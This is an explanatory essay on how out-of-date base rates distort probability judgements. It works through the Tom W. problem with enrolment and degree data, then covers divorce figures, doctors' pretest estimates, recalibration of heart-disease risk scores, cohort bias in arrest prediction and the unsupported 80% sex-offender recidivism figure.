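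Enrolment figures suit Tom W. better than degree figures, since he was still a graduate student. The Council of Graduate Schools' *Graduate Enrollment and Degrees 2025* (2025), a survey to which 536 institutions replied, reports that 74,609 people started graduate study in arts, humanities or education in fall 2024 and 52,796 in mathematics or computer science, a ratio of 1.4 to 1.

The ratios of 4.1 and 1.4, from a little over two years apart, are not directly comparable because the two sources count different things. The survey groups mathematics with computer science. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Distribution of master's students across science, engineering, and health fields* lists them separately, with 137,358 master's students in computing and 19,948 in mathematics and statistics in 2024. Removing mathematics in the same proportion raises the survey's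 ratio to about 1.6. The survey also leaves out programmes that lead to ordination, whereas the federal humanities figure for 2021-22 includes 12,592 master's degrees in theology. Colleges choose whether to reply to the survey, so those that train many teachers may be under-represented.

Computing enrolment has fallen since then. The National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Final Spring Enrollment Trends* (2026) reported that enrolment in computer and information sciences in spring 2026 was 8.4% lower than a year earlier at four-year colleges and 11.2% lower at two-year colleges. The Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026), published in October, reported larger declines of 12.4% at four-year colleges, 12.3% at two-year colleges and 10.4% among graduate students. Total enrolment hardly changed. The final figures for the fall term are due in January 2027 and may differ.

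Enrolment trends in some departments have reversed suddenly. At the University of Tennessee in Knoxville, undergraduate computer science enrolment grew for nine years in a row, from 291 students in 2015 to 672 in 2024, then fell 17% in one year (MarketWatch, 2026).

A one-year fall of 10.4% in the number of computer science students changes a probability only slightly. It raises the ratio of other students to computer science students by about 12%, so 1.4 to 1 becomes 1.6 to 1. It would take about six such years to halve the number of computer science students.

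### Tom W. with different years' figures

Suppose that a sketch like Tom W.'s is ten times as common among computer science students as among humanities and education students. The number is invented, since nobody has measured it, but it is generous for a sketch of a programmer. By Bayes' rule, the odds that he studies computer science rather than humanities or education are 10 divided by the number of humanities and education students per computer science student. The table below gives the answers for four base rates. Its last two columns are for people who give the description full weight but the base rate half its weight or none.

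| Base rate | Humanities and education per computer science student | Full weight | Half weight | No weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Master's degrees, 1970-71 | 76.9 | 12% | 53% | 91% |
| Master's degrees, 1985-86 | 13.6 | 42% | 73% | 91% |
| Master's degrees, 2021-22 | 4.1 | 71% | 83% | 91% |
| New graduate students, fall 2024 | 1.4 | 88% | 89% | 91% |

A person who reasons correctly can give a probability from 12% to 88% for the same student and the same description, depending on the year the base rate comes from. Somebody who ignores the base rate says 91% whatever the year, which is far too high with the 1971 figure but nearly right with the 2024 figure. With these numbers, the graduate students of 1973 were wrong to rank computer science above humanities and education for Tom, but the same ranking would be correct today.

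The description may also be weaker evidence of studying computer science than it used to be. Colleges awarded 1,588 master's degrees in computer science in 1970-71 and 51,338 in 2021-22, and a field with so many more students probably has a wider mix of personalities. If the description is now only five times as common among computer science students, the 2021-22 figure gives a probability of 55% instead of 71%.

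Then there is the choice of reference class, which can matter nearly as much as the choice of decade. The Council of Graduate Schools breaks down its figures for fall 2024 by sex and citizenship:

| New graduate students, fall 2024 | Arts, humanities and education | Mathematics and computer science | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 74,609 | 52,796 | 1.4 to 1 |
| Men | 20,462 | 34,543 | 0.6 to 1 |
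| US citizens and permanent residents | 66,535 | 23,142 | 2.9 to 1 |
| International students | 7,316 | 28,283 | 0.3 to 1 |

Tom W. is a man, and among men the computing group is the larger one. The row for men already accounts for his sex, so anyone using it should not count his sex again in the factor of ten for the sketch. If he is also American, the ratio lies between the rows for men and for citizens, but the survey's published breakdowns by field don't combine sex and citizenship. The ratio among citizens and permanent residents happens to equal the one the volunteers guessed in 1973 for all graduate students.

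### How far an old base rate moves the answer

The gap between the answers of 12% and 71% follows a simple rule. When a person gives an old base rate its full weight, the likelihood ratio cancels out of the comparison with the correct answer, as it did between the two groups in the engineer problem:

judged odds ÷ correct odds = old prior odds ÷ current prior odds

An out-of-date base rate multiplies the posterior odds by the same factor whatever the individual evidence is. The prior odds of computer science were 1 to 76.9 in 1970-71 and 1 to 4.1 in 2021-22. Someone who used the older figure in 2022 would have had odds about 19 times too low for any student, whether Tom W. or a cheerful student who hates computers.

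This factor is raised to the power of the weight a person gives the base rate, so at a weight of 0.5 the factor of 19 shrinks to 4.3. At 0.4, roughly the weight that Americans gave the base rate in the engineer problem in 2025, it is 3.2. At 0 it is 1, so the figure's age makes no difference. The factor measures only the effect of the figure's age, and a person can still be wrong with a current figure. The person at half weight in the table above says 53% with the figure for 1970-71 and 83% with the one for 2021-22, while the correct answer in 2022 is 71%.

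The factor is constant in odds but not in percentages. Strong evidence covers up an old base rate, as these answers for 2021-22 show.

| How many times commoner the description is in computer science | Correct answer | Answer with the 1970-71 figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1% |
| 10 | 71% | 12% |
| 100 | 96% | 57% |
| 1,000 | 99.6% | 93% |

In the middle rows, where the evidence and the base rate point in opposite directions and are about equally strong, using the old figure can make a likely outcome seem unlikely. Someone who sees that a student's timetable is full of programming classes has evidence closer to that in the bottom row, so they can use a base rate that is decades out of date with little effect on their estimate.

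### When an old figure is worse than none

Someone who knows that a figure is old can leave it out, which amounts to treating the two groups as equal in size. Whether that is better than using the old figure depends on how the sizes of the groups have changed.

To compare the two errors it helps to use log odds, the logarithm of the odds. On this scale, odds that are three times too high are as wrong as odds that are three times too low, and the likelihood ratio cancels, so there is one verdict for every description. Call the current ratio of the larger group to the smaller one R, and the old ratio S. Using the old figure causes an error of

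|log S − log R|

and treating the groups as equal, a ratio of 1, causes an error of log R. The old figure does better when log S is less than log R away from log R, which means that log S has to lie between 0 and 2 log R. Since 2 log R is the logarithm of R², the old figure beats even odds only when

1 < S < R²

For master's degrees in 2021-22, R is 4.1, so an old ratio is more accurate than even odds if it is between 1 and 17, the square of R. The 1985-86 ratio of 13.6 is inside this range. It makes the odds wrong by a factor of 3.3, compared with 4.1 for even odds. The ratios of 31 for 1980-81 and 77 for 1970-71 are outside the range, so a person with one of those would do better to assume even odds. Every ratio in the table from 1985-86 onwards is inside the range.

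The range of ratios that work better than assuming equal numbers narrows as the groups become more equal. With the survey ratio of 1.4 for new graduate students, the upper limit is its square, only about 2, and even the degree figure for 2021-22 falls outside the range. Among bachelor's degrees, computer science has overtaken education, so any figure from before 2018-19 shows the wrong field as larger. The belief that more students train as teachers than study computing was correct for decades, but it is now worse than having no idea which field is larger.

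Measuring the error in percentage points can change whether the old figure does better than ignoring the base rate. If a sketch is ten times as common in computer science, the correct answer is 71%. The 1985-86 figure gives 42% and even odds give 91%, so ignoring the base rate comes closer, although the old figure passes the log-odds test. If the sketch is equally common in both groups, the correct answer is 20%, and the old figure's 7% is much closer than 50%. With these ratios, the two methods have equal errors in percentage points when the sketch is about five times as common in computer science. The log-odds rule is useful for deciding whether to keep a figure for all sorts of future cases, but less useful for one case with strong evidence.

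People can also give an old figure partial weight. Someone in 2022 who gave the 1970-71 ratio of 76.9 a third of its weight would have acted as if the ratio were about 4.1 (76.9 to the power 0.33), which is almost exactly right. As in the imaginary city, this works only when the two groups have moved closer together. Between 1985-86 and 1995-96 they moved apart, as the number of bachelor's degrees in education for each one in computer science rose from 2.1 to 4.3. Someone in 1996 who gave the older figure half its weight would have acted as if the ratio were 1.4, which is further from 4.3 than the old figure of 2.1.

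### Why official figures are late

Official figures lag behind students' choices even in ordinary years. The federal table for 2021-22 dates from November 2023, well over a year after those students graduated. Most people who earned a master's degree that year had chosen their field in 2020 or earlier.

The delay has grown. In February 2025 the Trump administration cancelled the contracts for compiling the yearbook and later laid off most of the staff of the Education Department's research arm. Baker (2025), in *The US Department of Education is far behind on producing key statistics*, used archived web pages to count the yearbook tables available by about 1 June each year. The count averaged nearly 270 in earlier years and was 27 in 2025. A year later the department's annual report to Congress updated only 17 of 702 indicators, according to Sparks and Riser-Kositsky (2026), in *Feds Issue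 a Slimmed-Down Data Release on U.S. Schools*.

The government still collects much of the data. Chalkbeat's *School data goes stale after Trump cuts Education Department research arm* (2026) quotes a department spokesperson as saying that key collections have continued and that a new contract for the yearbook is on its way. But often nobody has turned the raw files into tables. Education Research Report's *New Data Release on Postsecondary Institutions and Degrees* (2025) reprints a federal notice from September 2025 announcing the raw data on degrees up to June 2024. Researchers can therefore work out the share of computer science degrees for 2023-24, but anyone looking for the official table will find figures for 2021-22.

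### Changing categories

Two figures for the same field can differ because statisticians have changed which subjects it includes. Federal statisticians treat data science as an interdisciplinary subject, and the long table of degrees lists interdisciplinary studies under humanities, so a master's degree in data science seems to count as a humanities degree. This made little difference in 2021, when there were 2,358 master's students in data science and analytics. By 2024 there were 14,140, about a tenth as many as in computing. Between 2023 and 2024, master's enrolment fell by about 6,200 in computing and rose by about 3,900 in data science, so some of the apparent loss in computing may be due to students choosing a similar course under another name.

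New courses in artificial intelligence will make it even harder to tell which field a student belongs to. Northwestern University is adding an AI major as its intake of computer science majors shrinks, and other colleges offer AI as a minor, according to ABC News' *AI boom means everyone wants to dabble in computer science* (2026). A psychology student with a minor in AI counts as a psychology student, though a friend who sees her programming might well take her for a computer science student.

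Statisticians also revise figures for past years. The 2020 edition of the National Center for Education Statistics' *Master's degrees conferred by postsecondary institutions, by field of study* lists 1,691 master's degrees in philosophy and religious studies for 2018-19. The 2023 edition lists 2,280 for the same year, and its count for theology is lower by the same number of degrees. Both editions give 1,693 for 2017-18, so the reclassification apparently skipped that year, and philosophy seems to drop sharply and recover in the newer table. This doesn't affect the ratios for Tom W., because both subjects belong to the humanities, but someone tracking philosophy alone would see a change that didn't happen.

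A revision can turn an apparent fall into a rise. The number of master's students in science, engineering and health in 2024 was 505,930, which is 1% lower than the unadjusted 2023 total of 510,866. But it is 0.3% higher than the adjusted 2023 total of 504,279 given in the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Enrollment of master's students and doctoral students in science, engineering, and health*.

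### Degrees, new students and all students

The number of new students is the right base rate for somebody who has just started a course, like Tom W. For a stranger on campus, the right base rate is the number of all students. This number gives more weight to courses that take longer to finish, because a student who takes four years appears in four annual counts. The effect is particularly relevant to education, where 55% of new graduate students were part-time in fall 2024, compared with 28% in mathematics and computer science.

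The number of degrees awarded is the right figure for people who have finished studying, and an old figure may be correct for them. If the neat, shy science fiction reader is a neighbour in her seventies who took a master's degree in 1971, her base rate is the ratio of 77 to 1, not the 2022 ratio.

When a field grows or shrinks quickly, the number of new students changes first, total enrolment follows as older classes leave, and the number of degrees changes last. MarketWatch reports that Carleton College in Minnesota has 73 seniors majoring in computer science but only 34 juniors. The college will therefore award many computer science degrees in 2027, during a slump in enrolment. Degree counts for the whole country may likewise stay high for a few years after enrolment starts to fall.

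### Bringing an old figure up to date

The safest way to combine an old ratio with news about growth is to take the level from the last good count and only the percentage changes from newer sources, because percentage changes depend less than levels on how statisticians define a field.

In 2021-22, the last year with federal figures, there were 4.1 master's degrees in humanities and education for every one in computing. Universities awarded between 203,000 and 212,000 master's degrees in humanities and education in each year from 2016-17 to 2021-22, so it is reasonable to hold that number constant. The number of master's students in computing rose 34%, from 102,199 in fall 2021 to 137,358 in fall 2024, which brings the ratio down to 3.1. Graduate enrolment in computing fell by 10.4% in fall 2026, and if it also fell by about that much in 2025, the ratio is back up to about 3.8.

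So the five-year-old figure is a slightly better guide to 2026 than one updated in 2023, at the top of the boom, which would have been about 2.9. The same two falls would raise the survey's ratio for new students from 1.4 to about 1.8, and probably further, since the number of new students falls faster than total enrolment. With limits of 3.8 and 1.8, a new Tom W. in fall 2026 would have a 72% to 85% chance of being in computer science, if his sketch is still ten times as common there.

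People without newer data may assume that the last change they know about continued at the same yearly rate. The federal figures in the first table allow nine predictions of the master's ratio from 1980-81 on, and in six of them, repeating the previous figure came closer than making that assumption.

Extrapolating the trend worked well while computer science was growing quickly. The figures for 1975-76 and 1980-81 gave a predicted ratio of 15.6 for 1985-86, and the actual ratio was 13.6. Five years later the prediction was 5.9 and the actual ratio was 13.2, because the boom had ended. The method failed in the same way for 2021-22, when it gave 1.8 and the actual ratio was 4.1. Nine predictions from one erratic pair of fields are weak evidence, but they suggest that a person who knows only that computing "has been growing" should adjust an old figure in that direction by much less than the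 full trend.

### "Half of marriages end in divorce"

The best-known base rate in the United States is probably an old one, that half of all marriages end in divorce. Around 1980, there were a little over 10 marriages and a little over 5 divorces a year for every 1,000 people, so this was a natural thing to say. By 2023, the federal figures were 6.1 and 2.4, and dividing divorces by marriages gives 39%.

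The ratio of divorces to marriages in a given year is a poor measure of how likely couples are to divorce, because most couples who divorce that year married earlier. If marriage becomes less popular, the ratio rises even if no couple is any likelier to separate. Demographers prefer to follow the couples who married in a particular year, and they mostly estimate that somewhat above 40% of recent marriages will end in divorce. These estimates are partly forecasts, because nobody will know what share of the couples who married in 2026 divorced until most of them have divorced or died. Complete figures are available only for older generations.

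This figure has stayed more accurate than those for Tom W. If the true share is 40%, the odds of divorce are 2 to 3, and someone who believes it is 50% uses odds of 1 to 1, which are too high by a factor of 1.5. For a couple whose age and circumstances halve their odds of divorce, the correct chance is 25%, but that person would say 33%. The saying probably misleads people more through its reference class. It covers all marriages, including second and third ones, which break up more often, while most people who quote it at a wedding are thinking about a first marriage.

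A base rate of 50%, as in the example of the two urns of poker chips, has no effect on a judgement, however much weight a person gives it. Someone who gives full weight to the claim that "half of marriages end in divorce" will judge every couple as if they had never heard it.

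## Doctors, courts and risk scores that rely on old figures

Doctors and judges who estimate probabilities for real people may rely on a figure from memory, one they have read, or a score with a built-in base rate. When researchers compare these probabilities with the best available evidence, the usual error is an overestimate.

### What doctors believe before a test

The pretest probability is the chance, before a test, that a patient has a disease. It combines the base rate among similar people with the evidence from the patient's symptoms. In *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021) described four patients to 553 American primary care practitioners, most of them doctors and about half still in training. The practitioners estimated the chance of disease before a test, after a positive result and after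 a negative one. A panel of physicians set the correct ranges using published research.

The last column of the table applies Bayes' rule to the practitioners' own starting estimates, using the likelihood ratios from that research.

| Patient and suspected condition | Median estimate before the test | Evidence | Median estimate after a positive test | Evidence | Bayes' rule from the practitioners' starting estimate |
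|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoker of 35 with fever and cough: pneumonia | 80% | 25–42% | 95% | 46–65% | 91% |
| Woman of 45 without symptoms: breast cancer | 5% | 0.2–0.3% | 50% | 3–9% | 41–63% |
| Woman of 43 with unusual chest pain: poor blood supply to the heart | 10% | 1–4.4% | 70% | 2–11% | 18–23% |
| Man of 65 with smelly urine but no pain: urinary infection | 20% | 0–1% | 80% | 0–8.3% | 69% |

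Every starting estimate was too high. Measured as odds, the breast cancer estimate was about 20 times too high and the pneumonia estimate was roughly 6 to 12 times too high.

An answer of 50% after a positive mammogram is about what Bayes' rule gives someone who starts from 5%, though it looks like base-rate neglect, which Morgan and colleagues list among the possible causes. The practitioners' answers for pneumonia and urinary infection are also fairly close to the last column. The heart patient was the only one for whom they greatly overestimated the test itself, treating a positive result as about ten times stronger evidence than it is. For the other three patients, most of the error was already in their estimates before the test.

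The same practitioners did neglect a base rate when the survey gave them one. One question repeated the Harvard problem about a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000, and the median answer was again 95% instead of the correct 2%. Perhaps they used their own figures for the four patients because they had just written them down. Morgan and colleagues acknowledge that this order of questions may not reflect how practitioners normally think, and one participant told them that estimating probabilities "isn't how you do medicine".

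They also misread some negative results. A negative mammogram should cut the odds of breast cancer to between a quarter and a twentieth of their earlier level, but the median estimate of the chance of cancer was 5% both before and after the test.

The source of the wrong base rates is less clear. Many of the practitioners worked in teaching hospitals, where patients are sicker than average, so their experience may have come from the wrong reference class. This could explain part of the error for pneumonia, but hardly a twentyfold error for a woman of 45 with no symptoms. Out-of-date knowledge is most plausible in the case of the man with smelly urine, because doctors have come to treat bacteria in the urine without symptoms as a separate condition from an infection. However, fully trained doctors gave him a 20% chance of infection and doctors still in training gave him 25%. If old knowledge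 were the cause, the fully trained doctors should have done worse.

The errors affect treatment. After a positive urine culture, 71% of the practitioners would have prescribed antibiotics to a man whose chance of infection was 8% at most. After a clear chest X-ray, 73% would still have treated the smoker for pneumonia, though antibiotics are often justified when an infection is only moderately likely.

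The result doesn't seem to be limited to the United States. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* reports interviews with 414 family doctors in Istanbul in 2021 and 2022. Their estimates were above the range supported by the evidence in all six situations, which included COVID-19 and three kinds of cancer screening.

### Heart-disease scores built on older patients

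A risk score gives doctors a probability calculated from data to use instead of their own estimate. The best-known American example is the Pooled Cohort Equations, which the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association published in 2013. They use a person's age, blood pressure, cholesterol and similar facts to estimate the chance of a first heart attack, stroke or death from coronary disease within ten years. Under the accompanying guidelines, doctors recommended a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, to most people with a risk of 7.5% or more.

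The American College of Cardiology's *Revised Pooled Cohort Equations for Estimating ASCVD Risk* (2018) notes that some of the original data came from a study in Framingham, Massachusetts, of men and women who were 32 to 62 years old in 1948. Rates of heart disease have since fallen, so a score that gives the old rates full weight will be too high for nearly everybody.

The size of the error depends on which people are studied. *Clinical Implications of Revised Pooled Cohort Equations*, based on 26,689 adults in six American studies, reports an average overestimate of 20%. The Emerging Risk Factors Collaboration, which pooled 86 studies with more than 300,000 people, found an overestimate of 41%, according to the American College of Cardiology's *A New Life for Old Algorithms?* (2019). Two of the three other scores it compared also overestimated risk, by 10% and 52%, and the third underestimated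 it by 10%.

Lee, Onwuzurike and colleagues (2025) made the most detailed recent check in *PREVENT and PCE Models for Estimating ASCVD Risk Stratified by Statin Exposure*. They applied the equations to 193,885 Californians in the same health plan who were 40 to 75 years old in 2013, and counted heart attacks, strokes and coronary deaths up to the end of 2023. None had heart disease, diabetes or a recent statin prescription at the start.

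| Risk band under the Pooled Cohort Equations | Average prediction | Observed, all patients | Observed, no statin during follow-up | Observed, some statin use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 2.1% | 1.5% | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| 5% to 7.5% | 6.2% | 3.6% | 6.2% | 2.3% |
| 7.5% to 10% | 8.7% | 4.5% | 8.3% | 3.0% |
| 10% or more | 16.8% | 8.0% | 13.3% | 6.0% |

In the top band, the equations predicted more than twice as many events as occurred, but they ranked patients by risk about as well as a newer score, described below. The C statistic measures this ability as the chance that a patient who has a heart attack or stroke had a higher score than a patient who doesn't. Random ranking gets 0.5 and perfect ranking gets 1. The old equations got 0.725 and the newer score got 0.723.

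### Good rankings with bad probabilities

A risk score can rank people well even if its probabilities are far too high. Suppose an old score gives three patients heart attack risks of 5%, 10% and 20%, but the odds of a heart attack have since halved for everyone. The true risks are then about 2.6%, 5.3% and 11.1%. The patients are in the same order, so the C statistic, which depends only on ranking, doesn't change. But doctors who recommend statins above a 7.5% risk would recommend them to two of these patients using the old score, and to only one using a correct score.

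The score has the right likelihood ratios but the wrong prior odds. By the formula for an out-of-date base rate, its odds are therefore wrong by the same factor for every patient, and dividing them by that factor corrects the score. Researchers call this recalibration. They compare the predicted risk for a recent group with the observed risk and rescale the score to match, leaving the effects of age, smoking and other factors unchanged.

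The Emerging Risk Factors Collaboration did this separately by age for all four of its scores. The share of people the scores classed as high-risk fell from 40% to 23%, and the scores agreed with one another much more often. For the Pooled Cohort Equations, the estimated number of people who would have to take a statin to prevent one event fell from 51 to 39.

The drawback of recalibration was that the share of future heart attacks and strokes that occurred in people above the threshold fell from 81% to 66%. Recalibrating by a common factor doesn't make a score better at identifying who will fall ill. It has the same effect on prescriptions as raising the threshold, which a doctor who knew the old score was too high could have done without changing the score. The corrected probability matters more to a patient who is weighing a daily pill against its side effects and would decide differently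 at 8% than at 17%.

A single correction factor may also be too simple. In the table above, the old equations overestimated the odds by a factor of 1.4 in the lowest band and 2.3 in the highest. Dividing everyone's odds by 2 would leave the highest band's odds slightly too high and make the lowest band's too low.

### The equations that replaced them

The American Heart Association introduced a risk score called PREVENT in 2023. In *Development and Validation of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations*, Khan, Matsushita and colleagues (2024) fitted it to 3.3 million adults in data from 1992 to 2017 and tested it on another 3.3 million. The calibration slopes, which compare observed with predicted risk and equal 1 when a score has the right level, were 1.03 for women and 0.94 for men.

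Other researchers have mostly confirmed the improvement. *External Validation of the American Heart Association PREVENT Cardiovascular Disease Risk Equations* (Scheuermann, Brown and colleagues, 2024) found that PREVENT predicted deaths better than the old equations in a sample representing 172.9 million Americans. *Performance of the American Heart Association’s PREVENT Equations* (Yan, Bacong and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion for 361,778 patients, a third of them Asian or Hispanic.

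A score based on recent American data, such as PREVENT, can still be inaccurate in other countries, though. *Validation and Recalibration of PCE, China-PAR, and PREVENT Models* compares the scores in 79,497 Chinese adults. For men, the Pooled Cohort Equations overestimated the ten-year risk by 35% and PREVENT underestimated it by 29%, while the two ranked people by risk about equally well.

In the study by Lee and colleagues, PREVENT came close to the observed rates for patients overall, but its predictions were too low for those who never took a statin. In its top band it predicted a risk of 12.1%, and 17.5% of these untreated patients had a heart attack, a stroke or a coronary death. The old equations were nearly right for untreated patients in every band except the highest. A doctor uses the score to decide whether to prescribe a statin, so the relevant risk is the patient's risk without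 one. On this reading the old figures aren't out of date for that decision, because they come from a population in which few people took statins.

The comparison probably makes the old equations look more accurate than they are. Lee and colleagues counted patients as statin users if they collected a prescription at any time before their follow-up ended, and a heart attack ended it. Someone who had a heart attack in the first year therefore had much less time to become a user than someone who stayed well for ten years. The gap between users and non-users is also too wide for the drug to explain. In the top risk band of the old equations, users had 55% fewer events than non-users, though only about one user in nine took statins for more than 80% of the period. The American College of Cardiology's account of recalibration assumes a reduction of 20%. The right figure for an untreated patient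 therefore probably lies between the two scores.

American guidelines adopted PREVENT in 2026 and also changed the thresholds for recommending statins. *Impact of the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline on ASCVD Reclassification and Statin Recommendations* applies the old and new rules to 6,098 people in a long-running study. The share who qualified for a statin fell only from 55.2% to 50.4%, so the new thresholds must have offset most of the drop in estimated risk. Of the people who no longer qualified, 4.9% later had a heart attack, a stroke or a similar event, compared with 6.0% of the whole group.

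### Predicting arrests in a younger generation

Courts and other agencies use similar scores to predict crime. *Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement* (Montana, Nagin and colleagues, 2023) tested what happens when a model is built on data from people only about ten years older than those it is used to assess. The data came from a study, with 1,057 participants, that has followed children from Chicago since the mid-1990s. The older group were born between 1979 and 1988 and the younger group in the mid-1990s.

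The researchers fitted two models to the older group to predict whether a person would be arrested between the ages of 17 and 24. The simpler model used well-known risk factors such as sex, family poverty and low self-control, and the fuller one started from 35 facts about each person. Both were accurate for the older group, but for the younger group the simpler model overestimated the chance of arrest by 89% and the fuller one by 56%.

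The error appeared in all three racial and ethnic groups the researchers compared, so it wasn't a form of racial bias. It also persisted among people with very low self-control. When the researchers included earlier arrests, which real risk scores rely on heavily, the overestimates fell to about 67% and 35%.

Recalibration is only a partial remedy here, because the links between risk factors and arrest also changed. In the simpler model, the general level of risk fell enough to cut everyone's odds of arrest by a factor of about 2.5. But having an immigrant caregiver was associated with lower risk in the older group and higher risk in the younger group, and growing up with a single caregiver became a much stronger sign of risk. In effect, the likelihood ratios had gone out of date along with the prior odds. Montana and colleagues also ranked the younger group by risk using two models, one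 fitted to each group. On average, only 53% of the people in the riskiest quarter of one ranking were also in the riskiest quarter of the other.

That figure probably overstates the change. With about a thousand people, two models would disagree somewhat even if nothing had changed between the generations. The researchers tried to rule this out by comparing different kinds of model within the older group, which agreed much more closely. But those models had all learned from the same people, so the comparison doesn't account for chance differences in who was in each group. The fuller model greatly overestimated the younger generation's risk, but it picked out who was at greater risk nearly as well as it had in the older group, with its C statistic falling only from 0.730 to 0.712.

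Chicago police made far fewer arrests in the 2010s than in the 1990s, so the models predicted too many. Some of the trends have since levelled off or reversed. A model fitted to the younger group could therefore predict too few arrests for the next one.

### Changed people, changed records or changed treatment

If an old score now overestimates risk, something has changed, but the overestimate alone doesn't show what. People may have become healthier or more law-abiding. Doctors and police may record events differently, so that the same conduct leads to fewer arrests. Or people may now get help that prevents the event, in which case the score may still be right about the risk they would face without that help.

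An earlier analysis of the Chicago data attributed about half of the difference in arrests between the generations to behaviour and half to policing. A police force forecasting arrests can ignore this distinction, but a judge assessing whether a defendant is dangerous can't, because the part of the fall that comes from policing is no evidence that young people have become safer. For that reason, the old model's probability of a crime may be less wrong than its probability of an arrest. Leaving out drug arrests, which depend heavily on police discretion, made almost no difference to the results.

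For heart disease, *Prediction of atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease mortality in a nationally representative cohort* notes that better identification of heart attacks and strokes, statins, and operations to reopen arteries did not fully explain the overestimates in earlier studies. The population itself may therefore have changed. But such a change is hard to separate from the effects of treatment, because doctors tend to treat the people whom the score marks as high-risk. The more consistently they do so, the more the score will seem to overestimate risk. Recalibrating it to the observed rates will then lower the probabilities for the patients whom treatment has kept well, and may persuade their doctors to stop treating people like them.

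Randomly withholding treatment would distinguish between these explanations, but it would be unethical where doctors already know the treatment works. Researchers instead compare people who happened to get treatment with people who didn't, and the statin figures show how much such groups can differ for reasons other than the treatment.

### "Frightening and high"

An influential but wrong base rate in American law appears in *McKune v. Lile* (2002), a US Supreme Court case about a Kansas prison programme that required sex offenders to list their past offences. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that the reoffending rate of untreated offenders had been estimated to be as high as 80%, and called the risk "frightening and high". He repeated the phrase a year later in *Smith v. Doe*, in which the Court upheld Alaska's public register of sex offenders.

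Ellman and Ellman (2015), in *Frightening and High*, traced the number to its source. The Court cited a 1988 manual for people who treat sex offenders in prison, and the manual cited a 1986 article in *Psychology Today*, a popular magazine. The article said that as many as 80% of untreated offenders go on to commit more offences, but gave no evidence. One of its two authors was a counsellor who ran a treatment programme in an Oregon prison, and he was contrasting untreated offenders with the men who completed his programme.

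By 2015 the phrase had appeared in 91 judicial opinions and in briefs in 101 cases. The measured rates are much lower.

| Group | Follow-up | Share with a new sex offence |
|---|---|---|
| 9,691 men released from US state prisons in 1994 | 3 years | 5.3% |
| 20,195 sex offenders released in 30 states in 2005 | 9 years | 7.7% |
| Low-risk offenders in 21 studies from several countries | 15 years | about 5% |
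| High-risk offenders in the same 21 studies | 15 years | 32% |

The first row comes from the Bureau of Justice Statistics (2003), published a few months after the decision in *Smith v. Doe*. The second comes from Alper and Durose's *Recidivism of Sex Offenders Released from State Prison* (2019). Both count arrests, while the 21 studies, which Ellman and Ellman cite from a review by the psychologist Karl Hanson and colleagues, count charges or convictions. Odds based on 80% are 48 times too high compared with the nine-year figure of 7.7%, and 8.5 times too high even for the high-risk group after 15 years.

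Official records miss crimes that aren't reported or don't lead to an arrest, so the real rates are higher. But if the true figure were 80%, police would have arrested fewer than one in ten of the reoffenders in nine years. So large a gap is unlikely because men who reoffend repeatedly have more chances to be caught, although arrest records alone can't rule it out.

The 80% figure may originally have referred to crimes of any kind, since the magazine article said "more offenses", not more sex offences. Alper and Durose found that police arrested 67% of the sex offenders for some crime within nine years, so 80% isn't a wild exaggeration for all crimes. But police arrested 84% of other released prisoners over the same period, so the rate for all crimes gives no reason to single out sex offenders.

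People kept using the Supreme Court's figure for sex offender recidivism after better ones appeared, as happens with old figures. Strictly, though, it was never an out-of-date base rate, because nobody has found a year in which it was accurate. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *The problems with the Supreme Court’s influential remark on sex offender recidivism* (2017) was still alerting defence lawyers to the weak evidence two years after Ellman and Ellman published their article.

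Some courts have also given the figure so much weight that information about the individual hardly counted. In one Kansas case, a 25-year-old man had consensual sex with a 15-year-old girl. A psychologist from the state's corrections department testified that he was unlikely to reoffend, but the state's supreme court upheld lifelong supervision, citing the high rate for sex offenders in general. The court was deciding whether lawmakers could reasonably be worried, not estimating the man's own risk, but the effect was the opposite of base-rate neglect because a wrong base rate outweighed all the evidence about him.

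Years without a new offence are also evidence about a person's risk. Hanson's group found that high-risk offenders who had stayed out of trouble for 15 years rarely committed a new sex offence. The two men who challenged Alaska's register had gone 12 years without one, which Ellman and Ellman say implied by itself a risk below 5%. A register that lists people for life in effect keeps using the base rate from the day of their release.

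Readers who learn that sex offenders are more than three times as likely as other released prisoners to be arrested for rape or sexual assault (7.7% against 2.3%) may also forget how few released prisoners are sex offenders. They made up 5% of the prisoners released in 2005 and accounted for 16% of the later arrests for those crimes. The other 84% were arrests of people who had been in prison for something else, most of whom would not have been on a register.

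### Old scores against unaided judgement

Defenders of old scores can reply that the alternative, a person's judgement, may be worse. Ellman and Ellman cite a long line of research in which formulas predicted behaviour better than professionals did. In a Canadian study of released offenders, assessors could adjust a standard score when they disagreed with it. Their adjustments made the predictions less accurate, mainly because they raised the estimated risk of people who didn't reoffend. An assessor who thinks a score is out of date may therefore change it in the wrong direction, for example by raising one that is already too high.

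Doctors also overestimated the chance of disease, by a factor of 2 to 10, while the Pooled Cohort Equations were too high by a factor of about 1.2 to 2. These are estimates of different things, so the comparison doesn't show which is better. Morgan and colleagues noticed that the doctors' starting estimates were most accurate for the heart patient, and suggest that this is because calculators exist for her condition. If so, a score can improve a doctor's sense of the base rate even when the doctor isn't using it.

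There is little reason to think that people adjust to social change faster than risk scores are updated. Montana and colleagues point out that a judge whose experience comes from the 1990s may overestimate the risk of a defendant born in 1996, just as their models did, but they had no data on judges. Judges also see only the defendants who come before them and seldom learn what happens to them afterwards, so they have little chance to notice a change.

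A risk score can rank people more accurately than a judge and still do harm if its probabilities are wrong. Montana and colleagues argue that the harm done by a wrong decision depends on the actual level of risk. If hardly anyone in a group reoffends, even the riskiest tenth may be people a court should release. A single score also repeats its error in every case, whereas judges' errors partly cancel out across a court system when they are in different directions. The doctors' errors could not cancel out much, since most were in the same direction.

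The stronger objection to the defence is that agencies could update their old scores, whereas the defence only compares an old score with no score. New York City's courts used a tool from 2003 to predict whether defendants would return for trial, and nobody updated it until 2020. Montana and colleagues suggest updating models frequently or giving recent cases more weight when fitting them, but they don't know how frequent the updates need to be.

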